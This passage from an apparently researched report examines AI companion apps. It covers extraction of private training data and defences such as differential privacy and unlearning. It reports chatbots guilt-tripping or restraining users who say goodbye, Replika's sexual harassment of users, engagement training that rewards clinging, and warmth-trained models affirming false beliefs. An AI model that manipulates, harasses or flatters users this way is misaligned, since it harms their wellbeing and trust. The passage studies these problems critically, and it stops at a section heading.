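The same tests show that a developer could easily get a falsely reassuring result. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every planted code appeared four times, but their median exposure reached the maximum when the researchers added other codes that appeared more often. With a constant learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights), codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 if they came early in training and 13.3 if they came late. Low exposure for a few planted codes is therefore weak evidence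 that real messages in the same data are safe.

### What fine-tuned models gave back

The experiments closest to intimate chats use emails, medical records and planted contact details. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) used emails from Enron, an American energy company, that were made public during an investigation. The training data contained 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 different samples with a phone number, some of them repeated. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers among training examples for other tasks. Both studies made three passes over the data, then gave the model the text that preceded a secret and checked whether it produced the secret.

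| Model (billions of parameters) | Training data | Recovered with fewer appearances | Recovered with more appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1) | Enron emails | 33.5% after 1 | 73.6% after 5 |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5) | Enron emails | 44.8% after 1 | 94.4% after 5 |
| Llama-3.2 (1) | Planted details | 16.4% after 5 | 94.7% after 20 |
| Gemma-2 (2) | Planted details | 46.9% after 5 | 88.1% after 10 |
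| Gemma-3 (1) | Planted details | 7.7% after 20 | 61.7% after 50 |
| VaultGemma (1) | Planted details | 6.3% after 20 | 45.8% after 50 |

Repetition itself causes much of the increase. Noor and colleagues tested this by planting the same 50 secrets in Gemma-2's training data at different frequencies. The model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

But the risk doesn't depend only on how often a detail appears. Llama-3.2 gave back 74% of the Enron numbers that appeared five times, but only 16% of the planted details that appeared as often. The Enron experiment used a learning rate 20 times as high, which probably explains part of the gap. The emails are also public, so some of the numbers may have been in Llama's pretraining data, and a number in somebody's email signature could appear in other emails too. The figures for a single appearance may therefore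 overstate what a model would learn from a couple's private chat.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the training settings more systematically, using student essays, clinical cases and invented job applications. Higher learning rates, smaller datasets and extra passes over the data all led to more memorisation. Memorisation kept rising after a model reached its best performance on unseen text, until training had gone on for roughly ten times as long as it took to reach that point.

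Stopping training when overall performance peaks reduces memorisation, but it protects rare secrets least. In one test, 1% of 2,000 training examples asked for a job applicant's favourite number, which appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly than when the researchers trained it on the same few examples alone. The other 99% kept improving its overall performance, so training continued, and each extra pass showed it the favourite numbers again. Couples' chats are similar, with thousands of messages about everyday things like dinner and a handful of confessions. The average loss mostly reflects the everyday messages, so a developer who tracks only that can miss the model memorising the confessions.

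Evidence is mixed on whether larger models memorise more. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey mainly of earlier work, reports that they do. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that smaller models gave back more of their training code after fine-tuning, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect if fine-tuning stopped at the best point. The fine-tuned language models in these experiments had at most 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial models.

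Text that serves only as context can leak too, though the best evidence suggests that it leaks less. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports to write follow-up plans. Names appeared in the reports but not in the plans. Given the text before a name and the name's first letter, a 1-billion-parameter model produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, but each total included only 15 different names.

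A looser count, which accepted any name from the dataset, was in the thousands. But the model already matched 3,974 different names before it was trained on the reports, presumably because many were common German names. A name's frequency in the reports also explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it.

In the earlier example, a model trained on Ben's replies is probably more likely to quote Ben than Ana, even though the developer used both people's messages.

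### Telling whether someone's messages were used

Just knowing that someone's data was used to train a model can reveal something private about them. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of a clinical model, where showing that somebody's record was in the training data could reveal their illness. The same risk would apply to a chatbot trained on messages to a suicide helpline or from a gay dating app.

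Researchers usually measure membership inference by the chance that it scores a random item from the training data higher than a random item the model never saw. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In Noor and colleagues' comparable runs without privacy protection, one test's results ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 across models. With other training settings, the same test exceeded 0.96 on several models.

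An attack that performs poorly on average can still work well against some people. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which membership inference barely beat guessing overall but was almost perfect for some patients. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

Membership scores were also poor predictors of what a model would reproduce. Noor and colleagues used the same test to predict which planted secrets their models would give back, and it scored only 0.54. A developer who tests for membership therefore still needs to test for extraction.

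Invented details protect people's privacy less than one might hope. In the Enron experiment, the models assigned higher probabilities to the phone numbers they had recovered correctly than to their wrong guesses, and these probabilities alone distinguished the two with a score of about 0.91.

### Why removing names is not enough

Phone numbers are easy to find because they have a recognisable format, but Brown and colleagues argue that most secrets don't. In their main example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, Bob asks about custody of the children, and he later mentions the divorce to Charlie. If only Alice's messages are deleted, Bob's question still gives away the divorce, just as Sam's reply gave away Daniel's test result. Deleting Alice and Bob's whole conversation still leaves what Bob told Charlie in a chat that Alice never took part in.

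A filter for private information can find the name "Alice", but it will have trouble detecting "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" It could flag a question about custody as sensitive only if it could infer what custody implies about a marriage. It can also miss a number spelled out in words.

Removing duplicates doesn't solve this either, because friends discussing a divorce repeat the same facts but rarely in the same words. A fact can also be repeated many times and still be private. Some 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for a year before publishing anything.

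Brown and colleagues' argument is mainly conceptual, but *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how much people tell chatbots. It examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share them. The dataset's creators had already filtered it for personal details, but a commercial detector still found some in more than 70% of users' queries, mostly names of people and organisations. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that this kind of detector doesn't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

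The 70% figure overstates the problem because it includes the names of fictional characters. The 15% figure depends on GPT-4's labels, which were about 87% accurate in the samples people checked. A free research chatbot may also attract unusually sensitive requests. But most of these users wanted help with a task, and people who talk to a companion as a partner may well reveal more.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be public. This would rule out nearly all the datasets behind the companions described so far, including those whose users had opted in. That seems too strict where everyone in a conversation has knowingly donated it, as the REALTALK participants did. Brown and colleagues also suggest a compromise that suits companions better. A developer could train the shared model on public text, then adapt a separate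 copy to each user's own messages and let only that user talk to it. Ben's copy might repeat Alice's secret, but only to Ben, who already knows it.

### Differential privacy and its unit

Differential privacy avoids having to decide which messages are sensitive, because it limits the influence of every record. A training method $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of models that training could produce,

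$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that would recite a particular message of Ana's. Adding that message to the training data can make training at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to produce a model in $S$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the factor is about 1.65, which is strong protection. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise to every update. Practical versions also allow a very small probability that the limit fails.

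The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. Suppose the developer protects each message with ε = 0.5, but Ana and her friends mention her divorce in 20 messages. Removing one message from the training data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$. Removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to $(e^{0.5})^{20} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The divorce is therefore protected only at ε = 10.

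The developer could instead treat everything one person wrote as a single record. That would cover all of Ana's messages, but not what Ben wrote about her. Treating each conversation as a record would cover her chat with Ben, but not his chat with Charlie. When people pass a secret on, no choice of record contains exactly the messages that reveal it.

Differential privacy can protect people much better in practice than its formula guarantees. Noor and colleagues trained their four models with $\varepsilon = 5$ per example and recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts. Some of those secrets appeared 50 times, which raises the limit to $50 \times 5 = 250$, practically no guarantee. A stronger attack might still have recovered something.

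Differential privacy lowered the models' accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Gemma-2 fell from 86.5% to 73.8%, Llama-3.2 from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma from 54.1% to 32.4%, which is about what guessing among the three possible answers would achieve. The experiments didn't measure conversation, so it is hard to say how much worse a companion would become. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that whenever differential privacy brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, it removed most of the gains from fine-tuning.

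Another way to reduce memorisation, which takes less computation, is to split the training data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the real model on the other. Whenever the real model gives a word in its training text a higher probability than the reference model does, a penalty discourages it from raising that probability further. Patterns that appear in both halves, such as how people say goodnight, incur little penalty, while one person's phone number incurs a large one. This removed most of the memorisation with little loss of quality, but it offers no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers who proposed it didn't test it against attackers who know about it.

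The method also assumes that each secret stays in one half of the data. If Bob's messages in one half and Charlie's in the other both mention Alice's divorce, both models can learn about it, and the penalty may treat it as general knowledge.

### Withdrawing consent after training

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Users can later ask the company to delete their chats, and California law gives residents a right to have their personal information deleted. But Brown and colleagues note that a model already trained on deleted text can act as an archive of it.

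If a person's messages were used only in fine-tuning, the developer can retrain without them by repeating just that stage, and can handle several months of removal requests at once. A company that trains the way Meta does would also have to find the replies it had generated from that person's chats, and retrain the preference model if that model had learned from them. Even then, the new model would learn whatever other people had written about the person.

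Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to avoid retraining it. Szep and colleagues tested a method called UnDial, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the words it should forget. On their datasets, UnDial and a method that taught the model to prefer text with the names masked generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did. Models trained with these two methods also leaked less when the researchers sampled many replies to each prompt.

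The improvement was only partial. On the hospital discharge reports, unlearning cut the looser count of leaked names by less than differential privacy, which had the largest reduction at just over 60%. The results of unlearning also depended on the quality and size of the list of names the researchers gave it.

The experiment also did not quite test withdrawn consent, because Szep and colleagues trained the model to forget one set of names and then measured leaks of different names. This shows whether the model became less likely to produce names in general, but not whether it forgot a particular patient who had asked to be removed. To test that, researchers would have to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the patient's record. For intimate chats, somebody would also have to list what the model should forget, and Ben's news about his mother could appear in many forms.

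A model that passes a test for leaking private text may fail it after further training. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on harmless facts made models leak more of the private Enron data they had memorised. Companion models often go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so a developer would have to repeat the test after each update.

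Model deletion, the remedy that the Consumer Federation raised over Character.AI, is blunter. The Federal Trade Commission has imposed it on three companies, by King and colleagues' count. Deletion removes the need to prove that a model no longer retains the data, but if the model runs a companion service, users attached to the model also lose it.

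## Guilt-tripping and clinging in companion apps

A companion model trained on couples' quarrels could pass every test for leaked names and still guilt-trip a user who says goodnight. Researchers have measured how often companions pressure people to stay, but it is much harder to find out where this behaviour comes from.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companions reply when someone tries to leave. Users could just close the app, so the researchers first checked whether users say goodbye at all. In three collections of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

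The researchers then tested six popular apps. Five were ordinary companion services, and the sixth was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the user and kept up a casual chat for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a ready-made goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

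| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
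| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Acts as if the user can't go without permission | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | Asking about dinner plans (an invented example) | 3.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

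PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

Emotional neglect is the clearest example of a guilt appeal, and it appeared after about 8% of goodbyes in the five companion apps. Counting "You're leaving already?" as a guilt appeal would raise the figure to as much as 21%. That count seems too broad, because a friend might say the same to someone who left after four messages. A message in which the companion grabs the user's arm is harder to excuse. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show how much more companions cling than people do.

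On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked characters at random from the popular ones shown on the screen. The results for these apps therefore describe what a new user is likely to encounter, and different characters could have produced quite different rates.

### What the tactics do to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. The participant could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how inclined they would be to stop using it.

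| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8* |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2* |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0* |

All five tactics significantly increased messages and time. A star marks a significant increase in the wish to quit.

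The paper reports that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is for messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out hook, although the averages in the table give a ratio closer to 16. Both ratios are large mainly because hardly anyone answered the neutral farewell. People who got the hook stayed for about a minute and a half and wrote around five words per message, typically something like "Sure what is it?"

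Participants also rated how they had felt right after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits with people writing a quick protest and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. These results are less certain than the effect on messages, because people rated their feelings only after the conversation had ended.

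The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

Guilt appeals kept people talking, but guilt did not explain the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship and the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in Replika for two years might react very differently. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the fear-of-missing-out hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. But it didn't test guilt appeals, and 15 minutes is too short to establish a relationship.

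The three experiments had 3,458 participants (the paper's summary gives 3,300). They suggest that clinging is a poor strategy for a company, at least with new users. Emotional neglect produced the fewest extra messages of any tactic and one of the largest increases in the wish to quit. Messages that played on fear of missing out kept people longest and didn't noticeably put them off, so a company has much more to gain from them.

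### Clinging and sexual harassment in Replika's history

Replika's users had complained about similar behaviour for years. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 conversation excerpts and posts from the forum r/Replika, dating from March 2017 to March 2023. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3% of them and sorted it into 13 types:

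- Control made up 6.2% of the harmful cases. It included clinging, such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me".
- Manipulation made up 3.5%. It included guilt-tripping and jealousy about the user's human relationships, but also pressure to buy things in the app, so there is no separate figure for jealousy.

These make up only about 1.8% and 1% of all the excerpts. Even those figures don't describe ordinary use, as with the Reddit screenshots that Chu and colleagues studied. GPT-4o also did most of the sorting and may have labelled too many excerpts as harmful. When people read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts, they found harmful behaviour in 22.7%.

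A low rate in forum posts is compatible with Replika's 31% in the farewell audit. De Freitas and colleagues looked only at replies to goodbyes, where clinging is most likely, while Zhang and colleagues looked at whatever users had posted.

Sexual pressure produced more complaints than clinging did. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika and identified 800 that complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Of these, 22% described advances that continued after the user objected, 13% unwanted photo exchanges, 12% flirting that led to a request for payment, and 11% safety measures that failed. One user had set Replika to act as a brother, but it still flirted. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

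The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of the reviews. That share doesn't measure how often the behaviour happened, because most users never write a review, and the researchers looked for complaints only among negative reviews of moderate length.

### The picture in late 2026

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about how users behave. The researchers analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. In 63.2% of the conversations, the user showed at least one behaviour that the researchers associate with emotional overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion or letting it judge an emotional matter. Observable harm connected to the relationship appeared in 10.5% of the conversations.

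The 63.2% figure uses a broad definition that includes sharing details of one's private life, which most people who talk to a companion do. Five conversations contained 61% of all the user messages that showed the behaviour, and only one user showed a compulsion to return to the chatbot.

In one of these longer relationships, a user who treated a chatbot called Alaric as a romantic partner felt "really guilty" about not making enough time for it. The guilt followed messages of support and admiration from the chatbot, not an accusation. A companion may therefore make an attached user feel guilty without using any of the six tactics, and a search for guilt appeals would miss such cases.

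Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often the chatbots clung or guilt-tripped. They also excluded 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-play, where a possessive character would be most likely to appear. The conversations end in August 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

### Where the behaviour could come from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open what causes the manipulative farewells. There are at least four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different.

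The first is that companions imitate human dialogue. If a developer fine-tunes a model on Ben's side of his chats with Ana, the model should use guilt appeals about as often as Ben did and phrase them like ordinary text messages. The behaviour should appear immediately after fine-tuning and weaken if the developer removes those conversations or trains on Ana's side instead.

A model could also learn to cling from fiction and role-play, since characters in novels often beg a lover to stay. In that case its replies should be melodramatic and contain narrated gestures, which is true of some. "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" reads like a stage direction, and few people would text it to a partner in a real goodbye. But people often role-play with companions in this style, so a model could also have learned it from chat logs.

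The clinging may also come from instructions. A character's creator may have described a jealous boyfriend, or the company may have told the model to keep conversations going. If so, clinging should vary greatly between characters on the same app and disappear when the instructions change. User-made characters could explain much of the behaviour on PolyBuzz and Talkie, but not on Replika, which gives each user a single companion. Replika's own instructions could still be responsible.

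The last explanation is engagement training. If it is correct, clinging should increase as a company trains on more user reactions, and the model should favour the tactics that get the most replies.

### How engagement training can reward clinging

Chai, one of the apps in the audit, described an early version of its method in detail in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. It used a version fine-tuned on novels and other literature, because training on standard dialogue collections had made the replies bland. A company could therefore build a popular companion without fine-tuning it on intimate conversations, which matters for the question of causes.

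Chai's researchers then trained a reward model, which scores replies much as Meta's preference model does. They took labels from what users did, such as whether they kept writing, asked for a different reply or gave a high star rating, instead of paying people to judge the replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one more message.

For each user message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies (four in the early tests), and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The chatbot's own weights did not change at this stage.

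Chai tested the method on its live app. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of new users who came back rose by more than 30%. Chai trained the reward model on 50 million partial conversations, which it released publicly and described as anonymised.

Such a label could reward clinging even if nobody at the company wanted the app to guilt-trip users. In the Jessie experiment, the neutral farewell drew an average of 0.23 further messages, while even the weakest tactic drew 0.93. A reward model trained to predict whether the user writes again would learn to score any of the five tactics higher than a polite goodbye, and a user's reply of "I said I'm leaving" would count as a success.

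More recent systems use similar signals. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) improved a social chatbot using signals such as the length and sentiment of users' replies. If longer user replies count in a chatbot message's favour, a guilt appeal that draws a long apology is rated as a good message. Meta's 2026 method for its social chatbots, described earlier, chose training examples partly by predicting whether the user would write again within ten minutes, which is very close to Chai's simplest label. The farewell audit did not include Meta's chatbots, so this shows only that the incentive still exists.

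Two findings suggest that engagement training is not the whole explanation. The fear-of-missing-out hook was by far the best tactic for getting replies, yet it made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies in the audit, while emotional neglect, the weakest tactic, made up 21.1%. A system trained only to maximise replies should have favoured the hook. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five companion apps, despite having published a method for maximising engagement. Neither finding is conclusive, because emotional neglect may work much better on the attached users whose chats provide the training data, and Chai may have changed its methods by the time of the audit.

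### Why outsiders can't identify the cause

The causes can also combine, which makes them very hard to separate from outside. Suppose a model trained on novels would cling after 10% of goodbyes. The company adds a reward model that always scores clinging replies higher, and the app sends the highest-scoring of four candidates. The app then clings whenever at least one of the four does, which is after $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, of goodbyes. An auditor would see the same rate from a model that had learned to cling 34% of the time from its training text, without a reward model. A character description that asked for a possessive partner could also produce that rate.

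Flourish's clean record shows that a companion can let people leave, and De Freitas and colleagues take it as support for their view that an app's purpose influences its behaviour. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its business model, and probably in its instructions and training, so any of these could explain its record.

Outsiders can still test part of the explanation. On Character.AI, a researcher could create a character with a name and almost no description, then compare how it and a popular boyfriend character respond to goodbyes. If the plain character rarely clung, the descriptions would be the likely cause. Separating the effects of dialogue, fiction and engagement training would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without each. Only the company can do that for its own app, although researchers can train smaller models to see whether traits pass from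 text to model at all. A company can catch the problem without knowing its cause by testing a new model with the same goodbyes before releasing it.

### Did web dialogues make Replika harass people?

The Live Science news report *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* described Replika's sexual behaviour as "likely rooted in its training" on more than 100 million dialogues from all over the web. This was the reporter's suggestion rather than a finding of the study, which analysed reviews and could not examine the training data.

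The suggestion also simplifies what the company disclosed. Replika wrote that it had trained its model on more than 100 million dialogues, had "historically" used open web data, and had since started training on user feedback. In a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika engineer Fedorenko said the company had fine-tuned GPT-2 on dialogues from Twitter. It then trained the model on replies that another model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had written for Replika users and that those users had upvoted.

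Namvarpour and colleagues' timeline suggests that web dialogues were not the main cause of the complaints. If they were, complaints should have risen and fallen with changes to the training text. Complaints did increase as Replika moved to generative models from 2020, which is compatible with the web explanation. But they surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews when erotic selfies became available for male avatars too. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline puts the event in December 2022.) Complaints then fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023.

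The fall is weak evidence of the cause, because a filter blocks sexual messages wherever the model learned them. The surge is more informative. Users described receiving a blurred sexual image followed by an offer of a paid subscription. A model can learn to flirt from Twitter, but the company had to build the image feature and the paywall. Web dialogues may explain why Replika could write sexual messages, but not why complaints rose so steeply in late 2022.

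Even so, a timeline of reviews is weak evidence. Replika ran sexualised advertisements, and a change in advertising can change who downloads the app and what they complain about. Press coverage can also prompt people to leave reviews.

User feedback is another plausible cause. Replika acknowledged that upvotes can lead its model to put likability ahead of accuracy. If people who enjoyed flirting upvoted flirtatious replies, training on those votes could have made the model flirt with people who only wanted a friend. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) faced a related problem when they trained Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3x on conversations with the public and had to learn from helpful users without learning from hostile ones. Feedback also directly influenced Replika's managers, who had considered limiting romantic conversations but kept them after users said that they helped with loneliness, according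 to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*.

Replika could test Live Science's web explanation if it still has its old models. It could send the same opening messages, written as someone looking for a friend, to the version trained only on Twitter dialogues and the version trained on upvoted replies, with selfies switched off for both. If the Twitter version made sexual advances as often as the other, that would be good evidence for the explanation.

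## The Oxford experiment on training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound friendlier and examined what else changed in the models' behaviour. They made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' mistakes.

### How the researchers made the models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The researchers filtered out unsuitable material and sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, creative writing and requests that ChatGPT had refused. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with instructions to keep the facts and content the same.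 They did not change the users' messages.

The rewriting could have introduced errors. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, but if 2% of all the rewrites had lost or softened a fact, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

The Oxford researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. They trained the first four with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They mainly compared each original model with the version trained on two passes through the data, because warmth levelled off after that.

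To measure warmth, they used a score called SocioT Warmth, which is roughly

$$W(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{close speaker}) - \log P(x \mid \text{distant speaker})$$

Here $x$ is the model's reply, and the probabilities come from GPT-2, an older language model. The close speakers, introduced by phrases such as "My friend said", are a friend, lover, mentor or idol, and the distant ones are a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. Human raters also found the trained models warmer. But the score measures how close the speaker sounds rather than how kind, so a guilt appeal could score well because a lover is more likely than a stranger to write one.

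### Errors, sadness and false beliefs

The researchers tested the models on 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They reworded the medical questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o graded the answers.

Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, a large change for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", a much larger figure that describes the worst conditions.

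Next, the researchers added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. Warm models' error rates exceeded the originals' by 11.9 percentage points when the user sounded sad, the largest gap. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

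The researchers also tested how the models responded when the user stated a wrong answer. In their example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model says it is sorry that the user feels that way, then adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

AI researchers call agreeing with a user's false beliefs sycophancy. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. The researchers summarise this as warm models being about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. But warm models also made more errors when users stated no false belief. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less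 reliable* (2025), puts the gap at 7.6 points without a stated belief and 11.0 with one. Only about 3.4 points of the gap therefore come from warm models being more easily swayed by the user.

A warm model can give a wrong answer even when the user hasn't expressed a mistaken belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while a warm one might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

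The averages also hide large differences between models. The 2025 version gives these increases in errors, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

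Sadness widened the gap for the two Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so the average result does not hold for every model. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, also lost the least accuracy when users were both sad and wrong. This is some reason to hope today's much stronger models would lose less too, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

### What the controls rule out

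Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with its tone, so the researchers ran several checks.

The researchers first checked whether the training had damaged the models more generally. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a general collapse of safety training doesn't explain the errors. However, in the 2025 version, the two Llama models declined 633 and 708 of about 14,000 medical prompts before training, but only 50 and 56 afterwards.

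Reply length explained little of the rise in errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 7 points.

In the most important control, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. This makes it unlikely that the choice of conversations, or fine-tuning itself, caused the warm versions of those three models to lose accuracy.

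Cold training is still an imperfect control, because cold replies also differ from the original ones. A concise, direct style may suit factual questions well enough to hide some damage from fine-tuning. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, which could explain part of the difference between them.

Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm without changing their weights. Accuracy often fell, though less than after training and not consistently, so instructions alone can produce the effect. In the 2025 version, the instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief, but it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points.

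### Why ordinary benchmarks can miss the change

A developer who ran only MMLU and GSM8K would have concluded that warmth training was harmless for four of the five models. Both tests use fixed-format questions with one right answer, and the questions don't include a user whom the model could comfort or contradict. The Oxford tests asked for free-text replies, in which a model can soften or omit a correction to keep the conversation pleasant. The researchers don't know exactly which features of a task trigger the errors.

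Free-text questions don't always reveal the increase in errors after warmth training either. Llama-8B's error rate rose by 0.2 percentage points on plain questions, but by 15.1 points when the user expressed both sadness and a false belief. People bring this mixture of feelings, beliefs and questions to a companion, and standard tests leave most of it out.

### A challenge to the explanation

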